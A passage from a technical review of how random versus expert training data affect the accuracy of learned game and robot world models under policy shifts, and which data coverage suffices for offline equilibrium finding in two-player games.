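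Finally, the chess datasets were of similar size, but the Othello tests compared a huge random dataset with a small expert one. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) also compares datasets of unequal size. It tests one small language model trained on 13.3 million chess puzzles and another trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish. On new puzzles, the first model's moves were legal 98.5% of the time and the second's 28.3%. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data, but the first model also had 244 times as many positions and was trained on puzzles, like those in the test.

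### Models of human games on random play

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, controlled for game length more directly. They trained four kinds of network on 10 million human chess games from Lichess. After each move, the network had to give the complete state of the game, including every piece, castling rights and the move counters. The network was given the players' moves, so it did not have to decide which moves were legal or good, and any loss of accuracy must come from failing to update the board correctly.

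The largest networks gave exactly the right state 99.95% to 99.99% of the time in new human games and 96.60% to 99.03% of the time in random games of the same length. The error rate was therefore at least about 19 times as high under the policy shift. In the random games, the networks had to apply familiar moves to unfamiliar boards. Unfamiliar moves alone do not explain the errors, because every move in the original random test set, taken as a pair of squares, also occurred in the training data.

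Accuracy fell much further in full-length random games. One network dropped from 98.71% in the length-matched games to 61.19%. An error in a move counter makes the whole state wrong, so some of these failures may come from miscounting moves in unusually long games rather than from misplacing pieces.

These results are clear evidence that training on human games leaves gaps that ordinary tests miss. They do not show that random games would be better training data, since Walker and Lyons trained no networks on random games. A network trained that way might have similar trouble with human games.

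Rohekar and colleagues looked for a way to tell when such failures happen. They gave random legal sequences to two networks trained on real games, one for Othello and one for chess. They then used the networks' attention weights, which control how much each move's representation draws on earlier moves, to reconstruct a graph of which moves depended on which. In Othello, for example, a move may be possible only because an earlier one flipped a particular disc.

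In both games, the networks were more likely to predict a legal move when the weights supported a clear graph. For Othello, the difference in clarity between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. This suggests that the networks had learned something about how moves depend on each other that carried over to random play. However, the result is a correlation, and both networks had trained on real games, so it does not compare training on real games with training on random play.

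### Unusual positions and changed rules

Mészáros and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn the rules even if it is never trained to predict a bad move. They trained their network on about 525 million positions from human games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best. The network receives the current board rather than a transcript, so it does not have to keep track of earlier moves.

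The training data excluded all positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise in standard chess through pawn promotion, so testing on them is a policy shift. Other tests changed the starting position, so they are rule shifts. One used two kings, up to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights, although a player in standard chess can never have more than ten knights.

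| Test positions | Kind of shift | Legal top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | None | 100% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | Policy | 99.6% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | Policy | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | Policy | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | Rules | 96.45% |
| Many knights and rooks | Rules | 90.2% |

The quality of play fell much more than legality. The network chose Stockfish's top move in 56.3% of ordinary positions, but in only about 30% of positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops and 2% of those with many knights and rooks. Puzzles were an exception, with 67.7% for unusual puzzles and 70.5% for ordinary ones. In the unusual puzzles, all the illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king. The network made this mistake in only four of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece, so it was not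 simply ignoring the rule.

Mészáros and colleagues also found that the network first learned to choose one legal move, and later to give legal moves in general a higher probability than illegal ones. Labels showing only the best move were therefore enough to teach it much of the difference between bad moves and illegal ones. The positions came from human games, including games with mistakes, so the experiment does not show that perfect games alone would be enough.

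Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves in the activations of Othello-GPT, which learns from game transcripts. The probes could also identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or came out of turn. Similar probes on a network trained on expert games could show whether it represents bad legal moves differently from illegal ones, even when it gives both almost no probability.

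### Rules without good play

Random play probably teaches a model which moves are legal better than expert play does. It gives every legal move some probability, and Balogh and Jelasity found that models trained on random games agreed more closely with the true set of legal moves than next-move models trained on curated games. A model trained on expert play can look more reliable when it chooses its own moves, because it needs only one legal move each turn and tends to stay in familiar positions. This advantage shrinks when opponents force the model into positions that experts rarely reach.

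A planner needs a model that recognises every legal move, even the terrible ones, though this may not matter to someone who wants a model to play like a human. If the planner treats moves with a low predicted probability as illegal, it may overlook a winning reply that the training players never found. A next-move model trained on random games is more likely to recognise that reply as legal, but it gives the planner no reason to prefer it, because the model has learned almost nothing about which moves are good.

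The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments vary several things at once. A fair test would train models on equal numbers of moves from random and expert games, with the same range of game lengths, and test every model on both kinds of play. It would also count illegal moves separately from wrong endings. Balogh and Jelasity's comparison of models trained on two sets of 500,000 games comes closest. The model trained on random games made fewer illegal moves, but the models were so unreliable that the result may not hold for larger datasets.

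## How accurate are predicted states, rewards and values when the policy changes?

A planner needs to know which moves are legal and to predict where each move leads, what reward it earns and how much the resulting position is worth. Several experiments since 2023 have tested these predictions under policies that did not produce the training data. Two used games with an opponent. The others used single-player tasks or simulated robots, where a policy shift means the same agent behaves differently.

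Data from random play should train a good model if random moves cover most of the states. But if the important states take skill to reach, the data will rarely include them, and the model should do badly once skilled players get there.

### A two-player game of apple picking

In Harvest, two players walk around an orchard and score one point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy players soon have little left to pick. A player can also tag a nearby opponent to remove them for a while. Each player sees only a 10-by-10 window of the orchard. A game lasts up to 100 steps.

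Smith and Wellman started from three policies for this game, one that moved at random and two that they had produced with PSRO (policy-space response oracles). PSRO looks for an equilibrium by repeatedly solving the game between the policies found so far and training a new policy to respond to the solution. They trained seven world models, one for each way of choosing one, two or three of these policies. Each model trained on a million transitions, split equally among all pairings of its chosen policies. They then tested every model on 16 pairings, including some with another PSRO policy that no model had trained on. Every model received both players' observations and actions.

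Smith and Wellman (2024), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, the published version of the study, give each model's *cross-entropy loss*. This is high when a model assigns little probability to what happens next, so lower is better. These are the averages over the 16 pairings:

| Training policies | Observation loss | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| First PSRO policy | 5.33 | 1.55 |
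| First PSRO policy and random | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| Second PSRO policy | 4.25 | 1.52 |
| Second PSRO policy and random | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| Both PSRO policies | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Both PSRO policies and random | 1.45 | 1.62 |

Adding random play cut the observation loss by more than half in all three comparisons but made no measurable difference to the reward loss. Random play alone gave the highest reward loss, although the uncertainty is large because each model had only five training runs.

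Accuracy ranks the models differently from cross-entropy. The model trained on both PSRO policies predicted 83% of observations correctly, and adding random play to the training data reduced this to 68%. Smith and Wellman attribute the drop to the many irrelevant observations that random play produces. The two measures can disagree because accuracy counts only the model's top guess, while cross-entropy depends on the probability the model gives the true outcome. A probability of 40% gives a loss of 0.9, even if the model ranks another outcome first, but a probability of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9. The model trained only on PSRO play was probably right more often, but very confident when it was wrong.

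The reward accuracies in the 2023 version are even easier to misread. The model trained only on random play scored 0.73 by predicting "no reward" every time, which is right on most steps. The other models did predict apples, and their wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, to 0.50 for the model trained on both PSRO policies.

Recall of rewards was 0.26 ± 0.07 for the model trained on both PSRO policies and 0.37 ± 0.11 after adding random play. Given these uncertainties, the true improvement may be smaller. Smith and Wellman argue that two PSRO players compete so hard that they strip the orchard of apples, which leaves few rewards in the data. Against a random player, a PSRO player faces little competition and picks more apples. Random play therefore seems to have helped by providing an easy opponent rather than by exploring the orchard well.

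Seven of the 16 test pairings include the random policy, so adding random play to the training data also makes that data more like the test. The average improvement in prediction may therefore be larger than the improvement for games between two skilled players.

Smith and Wellman also measured how much the models helped a player learn to beat the held-out policy. A player that learned only from real games averaged 23.0 points. Players that first practised inside a world model, and then had the same amount of real play, averaged 31.2 with a good model and 26.1 with a poor one. The best planner, which also looked one move ahead and kept practising in the model, averaged 44.3 with the good model and 33.1 with the poor one. Looking ahead without any practice in the model gave only 10.0, less than learning from real games alone, so using a learned model can also hurt performance. In all these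 tests, the real opponent policy chose the opponent's moves inside the model, so the model supplied only the rules.

The models were much less useful for predicting the result of a whole game. Smith and Wellman used them to estimate the payoffs for every pairing and compared the estimates with the real payoffs. The square root of the summed squared errors was generally above 100, and above 1,000 for several models. For comparison, a player who picked an apple on every step would score 100.

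Dyna-PSRO trains a world model on the games that PSRO already plays and uses it to train each new policy. In Harvest, it found a solution with no measured regret after 3.2 million experiences, each 20 steps long. The lowest regret PSRO alone reached within 20 million experiences was 5.45. Dyna-PSRO also reached lower regret than PSRO in a version of Harvest with image input and in an extended version of rock-paper-scissors. These regret figures are lower bounds because they count only policies that either method found.

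The results in Harvest only partly match the expectation. Random play alone was a poor source of rewards, but skilled play alone also left large gaps, and mixing the two gave the lowest observation loss.

### A maze where random play goes everywhere

In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared random and near-expert data more directly, but without an opponent. One of their two tasks was FourRooms, a small grid maze in which a single agent walks to a goal. For the random data, starting states and moves were both chosen uniformly at random. The near-expert data came from three trained policies: one given the layout and the goal, one given only a view of its surroundings, and one whose training was stopped early.

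The maze is small enough to test a model's predictions for every state and every action. On this test, models trained on random data were the most accurate, and models trained on data from near-expert policies needed much more data to match them.

Bateman and colleagues trace the difference to how much the data reveal about the effect of each action. They measure this by the *conditional mutual information* between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S:

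$$I(A;S' \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here p(·|s,a) is the distribution of next states after action a in state s, and p_π(·|s) is the same distribution averaged over the actions that policy π chooses. D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ. If a policy always makes the same move in a given state, the two distributions are identical and the information is zero. A model can then predict the training data perfectly without using the action. If the policy chooses equally among four moves that lead to four different states, the information is two bits.

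They prove that no model can benefit more than this from seeing the action. The theorem assumes that the same policy generates the training and test data, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model trained on an expert's narrow choices can correctly predict the effects of other moves. Across the models they trained for FourRooms, the benefit from seeing the action had a correlation of 0.979 with simulation accuracy.

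The maze result supports the expectation, but the test favoured random data because it gave every state and action equal weight, which is almost exactly how the random data were distributed. The advantage might have been smaller in a test on the routes that good players take. Random data also did much worse when every episode began from a fixed starting point, so most of the benefit came from the random starting states. Ordinary board games always begin from the same position, so random self-play resembles the fixed-start version.

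### A robot that has to push a block

In the second task, Push-T, a simulated robot arm has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and the world models predict video of the arm and the block. Bateman and colleagues tested the models on two policies that differed from the expert. One was a weak imitation of the expert, and the other had learned to push the block away from the target.

The table shows recall for the tip of the arm and for the block in 33-step rollouts. Recall is the share of each object's true pixels that the model predicted correctly. "Recovery" episodes contain mistakes that the robot then corrects.

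| Training episodes | Weak imitator: arm | Weak imitator: block | Push-away: arm | Push-away: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 curiosity-driven | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 chosen by AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |

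Using a hundred times as much expert data barely improved predictions of the weak imitator's arm. Experts rarely vary their movements in a given situation, so more episodes add little new evidence. Training on the 3,000 recovery episodes gave better predictions than training on the 300,000 expert ones in three columns and about equally good predictions in the fourth.

Exploring more widely had mixed effects. Curiosity-driven episodes, collected by a policy that seeks out whatever its own predictions get wrong, improved recall for the block but reduced it for the arm. In a shorter test, adding random episodes to the expert data also did not consistently help for the arm, although random data had worked best in the maze. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such episodes form isolated "islands" that a model cannot connect to the rest of its data. With larger datasets, broader data helped, but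 the best source depended on the test policy.

AIM, the paper's own method, rewards the robot for actions whose effects are easy to tell apart and for visiting states that are rare in the existing data. Its exploration starts from the expert demonstrations and spreads outwards. Adding 500 episodes collected this way gave by far the best predictions of the weak imitator's arm, but not of the block under the push-away policy.

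The Push-T results support the second half of the expectation, since an arm moving at random is unlikely to push the block through many useful positions. They also show that data from skilled behaviour can be too narrow. The most useful episodes here stayed close to skilled behaviour but included more variety and more mistakes.

### Broad and narrow experts

Two equally successful players can differ in how many starting positions their successful games cover. Suppose one robot policy succeeds half the time from every starting position, while another always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the rest. Given 32 attempts from each position, the first will almost certainly succeed at least once from every position, but the second will still fail from half of them.

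Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that robot policies tend to drift towards the second kind as they train longer on the same demonstrations. An earlier version of each policy had a similar success rate to the final one on single attempts, but it succeeded from more starting positions when given many attempts.

Sun and colleagues then used both versions to collect data in two simulated manipulation tasks. For each version, they trained a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of an action, on the original demonstrations and the new episodes. Each critic ranked the same eight candidate actions in new states. To find the right order, they tried each action 16 times in the simulator and counted the successes.

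With data from the earlier version, the critic ordered pairs of actions correctly 53.4% of the time in a threading task and 58.9% in a mug-cleanup task. With data from the final version, it was correct 52.1% and 54.7% of the time. All four critics were weak, since guessing would give 50%, and the differences are small. The correct order is also uncertain, because a success rate from 16 attempts has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points.

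A second comparison gave clearer results. Sun and colleagues added only the successful new episodes to the demonstrations and trained new policies on the combined data. In the threading task, the success rate on single attempts was 37.1% with the earlier version's episodes and 32.1% with the final version's. In the mug task, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%.

These experiments used policies and critics rather than world models, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest that skilled players can also produce broad data. One who can succeed in many situations may provide better training data than an equally successful player who has specialised.

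### When the opponent changes and part of the map is hidden

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters, called StarWM, to predict what a player will see five seconds later. StarWM's input describes what the player sees now and plans to do. It does not include the opponent's actions, so StarWM is a joint-system model.

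StarWM's training data came from games on one map between a scripted player and the game's built-in opponent at levels 6 and 7. Zhang and colleagues tested StarWM first on other games from this collection and then, without retraining, on five games in which the same scripted player faced level 5 on a larger map. Their baseline used the current observation as the prediction. Each cell gives StarWM's error followed by the baseline's, and lower figures are better.

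| Prediction | Familiar map and levels | New map and level |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals (relative error) | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.66 |
| Own units and buildings (position error) | 3.46 / 8.37 | 2.55 / 5.29 |
| Enemy units' health (percentage points) | 7.90 / 9.15 | 11.88 / 14.48 |
| Enemy units and buildings (position error) | 18.09 / 16.13 | 22.02 / 18.23 |

The position error is an average distance with a penalty for missing or invented units. Distances are hard to compare across maps of different sizes, so the error relative to the baseline is more informative. For the player's own side, StarWM's position error was 59% below the baseline in the familiar games and 52% below it in the new ones. For the enemy's side, it was 12% above the baseline in the familiar games and 21% above it in the new ones.

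StarWM's predictions about its own side therefore carried over well. Resources and construction follow fixed rules, and the scripted player had not changed. Before the shift, its predictions of enemy positions were already worse than copying, so the new opponent cannot be the main cause of their poor accuracy. The player cannot see most of what the enemy is doing, and a version of StarWM given the last three observations reduced the error only from 18.09 to 17.87 in the familiar games.

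None of the training games used random play, so the difference between random and skilled data cannot explain this pattern. The deciding factor is how much each prediction depends on an opponent whose actions the model does not receive. Even this test does not isolate the effect of the opponent, because the map also changed, which is a rule shift.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model play the game by proposing actions, which it could revise after StarWM predicted their results. This changed the player's own policy as well, since StarWM was trained only on the scripted player's games. Against the unfamiliar level 5, a 32-billion-parameter language model won 10 of 20 games with StarWM and 4 of 20 without it. If StarWM made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

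Some of the benefit probably came from simply reconsidering the first choice. In a separate test against level 7, a player using a smaller language model won none of 20 games without revision. It won one when it revised its choice without a prediction, two when an untrained model supplied the prediction, and four when StarWM did.

### Larger errors do not always mean failed plans

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) also used the Push-T robot task in *stable-worldmodel*, but varied the test data instead of the training data. They took world models trained on expert episodes and tested their planning in four settings of 256 trajectories each. The first two settings used expert trajectories, one from the training data and the other from a held-out set. The third used trajectories from a random policy, and the fourth did too, but with changes to the colours, shapes, sizes and background.

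Prediction errors grew as the settings moved further from the training data. This agrees with the idea that experts avoid situations that random behaviour often produces. But within each setting, successful and failed plans had largely similar prediction errors, so the size of the error did little to predict whether a plan would work. The result held for both models tested, LeWM and PLDM.

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause planning failures, rather than the size of the prediction error itself. Their experiment does not prove this, because an average error does not distinguish errors that can ruin a plan, such as a slightly misplaced block, from harmless ones, such as a slightly misplaced background. An error also does no harm if the planner would have chosen the same action without it, as in the safe-or-risky game.

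Only the step from expert to random trajectories is close to a pure policy shift. The fourth setting also changes the task's appearance and the objects' shapes and sizes. In a separate test, changing only the background colour reduced LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. The experiment did not include a model trained on random data, so it cannot show which source of training data would have been better.

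### Values that MuZero has not learned

He et al. studied how MuZero's predictions change as its own play improves. They used three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages of training.

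For each state, they listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. They compared the model's predicted rewards for each sequence with the real ones. In all three tasks and at every stage of training, the error tended to be larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to play. The pattern became clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' play became less varied.

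Unlikely sequences might also be harder to predict for other reasons. In the landing task, for example, they may end in a crash more often. To help answer this objection, He and colleagues used the model from each stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from each of the other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, so later models also predicted earlier, weaker play less accurately than play from their own stage.

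Early models made large errors about later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This fits the expectation about skill, since an agent that soon drops the pole collects little data about keeping it upright for long. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where He et al. suggest that their five-step horizon may have been too short for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

These errors limit planning, because searching longer in a model will not find a better policy if the model does not predict higher returns for it. He and colleagues tested this by removing MuZero's *policy prior*, the network's estimate of which actions are worth trying, so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model, to measure the model's own contribution.

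Without the prior, the search partly worked in Cart Pole but did much worse than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, the search improved on the network's immediate choice in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than it did with the true rules. It gave no improvement in Breakout.

The test is harsher than normal use of MuZero, because random continuations move the model away from the policy it was trained on, even when the prior guides the first moves. Comparing against search with the true rules controls for much of this in the first two tasks. In Breakout, removing the prior did not hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true rules, so model error may not be the main reason for the failure.

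Besides saving time, the prior can reduce the model errors that a search encounters. He and colleagues measured these errors in Cart Pole on the sequences that each search examined. A search with the prior stayed closer to the actions that the agent had usually taken in training, and the model's value errors were smaller. This bias towards usual actions also makes it harder to discover a good policy that is very different from the current one.

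This protection would be less reliable in a game with an opponent. In board games, MuZero's search also uses the prior on the opponent's turns, so it rarely explores unusual replies that a stronger opponent might choose.

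## What training data are enough to find optimal play?

Training data rarely contain every position of a game, but a player can often find optimal play without data on every position. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked which parts of a game the data must contain to make this possible. They studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and allowed any learning method and any amount of data.

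Data that cover one optimal policy can be enough for a single decision-maker. Suppose one option in the records yields a reward of 0.75, another yields 0.25, and a third never appears. Anyone who knows that the records include the best option can ignore the third and choose the first. In a two-player game, the same knowledge may not help.

### One missing payoff

Cui and Du prove this with a game in which each player has two actions. The table shows the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to keep low.

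| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player: down | missing | 0.75 |

The missing payoff is 0 in one version of the game and 1 in the other. The only Nash equilibrium is up and left in the first version, and down and right in the second. The data contain both combinations, so they cover the equilibrium in either version. But both versions produce identical data, so no method can determine from the data which version generated them.

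The answer "up and left" is exactly right in the first version but has an exploitability of 0.75 in the second. If both players instead choose each action half the time, exploitability is 0.25 in both versions. Cui and Du show that no method can guarantee less, however many games it is trained on.

The example also works if the players take turns. After the first player moves down, there are two possible replies, and the records contain only one. The other is either a refutation or a blunder. The danger is again a missing refutation, but here the training players never played it at all.

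### Covering every one-player deviation

Cui and Du propose a condition called *unilateral concentration*, or unilateral coverage. The data must contain every state and action that can occur when one player follows an equilibrium policy and the other plays in any way. This condition is stronger than covering only the equilibrium but weaker than *uniform coverage*, which requires every state with every combination of actions.

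Each half of the condition corresponds to half of a proof of the game's value. Showing that the first player can guarantee that value requires the results of its equilibrium policy against every reply, and showing that it can't guarantee more requires the results of everything it might try against the second player's equilibrium policy. The solution of checkers has the same structure, so it could leave out many positions.

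Unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case. The data in the example lack only one deviation from the equilibrium, yet every method fails, so no weaker coverage condition can guarantee success in all games. Particular games may need less coverage. For example, if the data show that the first player can force a win, they don't need to include the results of that player's other moves.

Unilateral coverage can require far less data than uniform coverage. In the earlier example of a 12-move game with four legal moves on each turn, suppose that every line leads to a different position and each player has one fixed equilibrium policy. Uniform coverage requires all 16.8 million lines. When one player sticks to its equilibrium policy, only the other player's six moves vary, which leaves 4⁶ = 4,096 lines. Unilateral coverage therefore requires 4,096 lines for each player, or 8,191 in total,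 because the two sets share one line.

Cui and Du use a coefficient, C*, to measure how well a dataset meets the condition. C* is the largest density ratio between the games that unilateral coverage requires and the games in the data. If the game has several equilibria, C* is calculated for the one that the data cover best.

### How pessimism makes this enough

Cui and Du also give a method, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, that works under unilateral coverage. It starts at the last move and works backwards, estimating the value of each combination of actions from the data. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate to get a lower value, and adds the margin to get an upper value. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the combination occurs in the data. The first player takes its policy from the equilibrium of the game with the lower values,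 and the second player from the equilibrium of the game with the upper values, so each assumes the worst about whatever the data leave out.

For example, suppose the data now include the true payoff for down and left, which is 0, but lack the payoff for down and right. The first player assumes the missing payoff is 0 and chooses up. The second player assumes it is 1 and chooses left, because playing right could lose 1, while playing left loses at most 0.25. They therefore play up and left, which is the equilibrium whatever the missing payoff is.

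The two sets of values also limit how exploitable the resulting policies can be, because the first player secures at least the lower value and the second concedes at most the upper one. If each recorded payoff is exact, both values are 0.25 in this case, so the data are enough to prove that the policies are optimal. In Cui and Du's original example, the lower value is 0.25 and the upper one is 0.75, so exploitability could be as high as 0.5.

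The general proof shows that the first player's loss is at most twice the sum of the margins in games between its equilibrium policy and some particular opponent. Those games are one-player deviations from the equilibrium. The data therefore cover them, and the margins shrink as the data grow. For a game with S states, A and B actions for the two players, and H moves, a refined version of the method trained on n games achieves, up to logarithmic factors,

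$$\text{exploitability} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}}$$

Halving the error takes about four times as many games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that a similar method for endless games needs data in proportion to A + B instead of AB, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. If each player has 30 actions, this factor is 60 instead of 900. Yan and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

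These theorems assume that each combination of state and actions must be learned separately. Like the earlier error bounds, they can therefore be too pessimistic about a network that generalises well.

### Solving a learned model of poker

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, tried a simpler approach with neural networks. (This is a different group from the one that created Othello-GPT.) They generated records of small games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, the larger Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and phantom tic-tac-toe. "Random" records came from players who moved at random, "expert" records from players who followed an equilibrium policy, and "learning" records from games a solver played while it was improving. They also mixed random and expert records in different proportions.

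Li and colleagues trained an environment model on each dataset. Given the state and the current player's action, the model predicted the next state, all the players' rewards, the legal actions and whether the game had ended. They then ran standard equilibrium solvers, including PSRO and Deep CFR, on the model in place of the real game. Deep CFR repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. In two-player Kuhn poker, the two solvers gave almost the same results, so the remaining errors probably came from the model. For comparison, they also trained networks to imitate the recorded players.

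In the two-player poker games, solving the model worked well with data from random players and slightly worse with data from experts. Imitation worked better with expert data than with random data, because perfectly imitating a random player produces random play.

Random play soon covers all of Kuhn poker, which has only 30 possible combinations of deal and betting. 500 random games have a better than 99.9% chance of including them all, and the Kuhn datasets contained 500 to 5,000 records. Expert play leaves gaps even in a game this small. For example, an equilibrium player who holds the lowest card never calls a bet, so a model trained on expert records must predict the loss from calling without any examples.

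Li and colleagues then combined the two policies, giving imitation weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They report that the best combination beat both original policies in every case. As expected, imitation received more weight when the data contained more expert play. However, they chose the weight by measuring the exploitability of all 11 versions in the real game, which someone with only the records could not do. Since weights of 0 and 1 give the original policies, the best of the 11 could not have scored worse than either.

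Imitating experts is also riskier than the poker results suggest. Suppose two perfect tic-tac-toe players always play the same drawn game. An imitator can copy them without error and still not have learned how to answer a different move. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that, in general, even an imitation error of zero does not guarantee an equilibrium. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) show that no method using only the experts' records can avoid depending on a coefficient that measures how well the data cover deviations. Their methods avoid this dependence by asking the experts what they would do in further positions.

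Hidden information also complicates the coverage conditions, because Cui and Du assume that both players see the whole state. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player has private information and both choose once, at the same time. Hiding information changes the equilibrium and therefore which data a learner needs. In one family of games with K kinds of private information per player, the coverage coefficient is 4K when the information is hidden and 4K² when both players can see it. With other training policies, hiding information can make the coefficient larger. The learner in this theory still needs records that show both players' private information.

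### Why one method needs more data than another

Li and colleagues state that uniform coverage is the minimal condition under which their method converges to an equilibrium. This is compatible with Cui and Du's result, which is about a different method, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration. That method assumes the worst about missing data, separately for each player. Li and colleagues' method instead uses the network's predictions where data are missing, then solves the resulting game.

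The game below shows how this can go wrong, for the same reason as in their counterexample. The payoffs are again the first player's.

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: up | 0 | 0 |
| First player: down | −1 | missing (really +1) |

Up and left is an equilibrium, and the data contain both deviations from it, so they satisfy unilateral coverage. If the network predicts 0 for the missing payoff, right looks as good as left for the second player, and the solver may choose it. In the real game, the first player can then play down and gain 1. A pessimistic second player would allow for a payoff of +1 and play left at least half the time, which is safe.

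The true equilibrium is still an equilibrium in the model here. This holds whenever the data satisfy unilateral coverage and the model fits them exactly, because the data then contain everything needed to check that equilibrium. But the model can also have false equilibria, and the solver may return one of them instead. Li and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough when the game described by the data has only one equilibrium. Their stronger condition guarantees that a solver without pessimism will succeed in every game, but some games do not require it. The problem does not come from using a model, since Yan and colleagues' pessimistic method also estimates the transition function from the records and plans with it.

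Another way to remove false equilibria is to change the game. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study two-player games in which both players choose once, at the same time, and they penalise each player for departing from a fixed reference policy. The altered game has exactly one equilibrium. They prove that a learner can then fit the payoffs and solve the fitted game without pessimism, and that the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. They still assume unilateral coverage. The solution is also an equilibrium of the altered game, so if the reference policy is random play, the penalty pulls the players towards random moves that an opponent could exploit in the original game.

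### A bargaining game too large to cover

Nguyen and Wellman tested these ideas on a game in which even unilateral coverage is unattainable. Two players divide a pool of five to seven items of three types. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 17 to 18 points to a player on average. They take turns making offers until one player accepts. If they make no deal within ten turns, both get nothing. The game is not zero-sum, because both players gain from an agreement.

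Each dataset contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games. In half of the datasets the players moved at random, and in the other half they followed a mixture of five approximate equilibria that PSRO had found in the real game. Nguyen and Wellman's method, COffeE-PSRO, trains four networks on the recorded games and runs PSRO inside the resulting model. It measures uncertainty by ρ, the largest disagreement between any two networks about the rewards.

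The method has two penalties. The first applies while a new policy learns to respond to the current opponent. Instead of the predicted reward r̄ alone, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\bar r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,\rho(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This idea comes from the single-player method MOPO, and it steers the policy away from situations where the networks disagree.

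The second penalty is specific to games. In a fraction α of the training games, the opponent moves at random and the policy learns only to keep disagreement low. It therefore learns to favour situations in which the model can predict the results of many different replies. This is a rough substitute for unilateral coverage, since checking an equilibrium requires data on the opponent's alternatives. The fraction α falls to zero over the first ten rounds of PSRO.

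COffeE-PSRO also uses a cautious method to choose the mixture of earlier policies that the next policy trains against. It compares the highest and lowest payoffs that the four networks predict, and searches for a mixture with low worst-case regret.

Nguyen and Wellman compared their method with Li and colleagues' plain model-based method and the version that mixes in imitation. The table gives the two players' combined regret in the real game, averaged over ten runs.

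| Training games | COffeE-PSRO | Plain model | Model with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 equilibrium | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 equilibrium | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 equilibrium | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 500 random | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 random | 2.40 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 random | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |

All three methods did better with equilibrium data than with random data at every dataset size. The plain method had lower regret after 500 equilibrium games than after 2,000 random ones. Pessimism helped most with the larger random datasets. Its advantage with 1,000 equilibrium games was small enough to be chance. With 500 random games, the imitation mixture did best. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that such a small and weak dataset contains too little information to show where caution is needed.

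Results varied considerably between runs, and the plain method's regret had a standard deviation of 2.16 with 2,000 random games. Nguyen and Wellman tuned their penalties and the imitation weight by measuring regret in the real game, using datasets of 1,000 random games, and kept the same settings for all the other datasets. Their results, too, therefore relied on the real game as well as the records.

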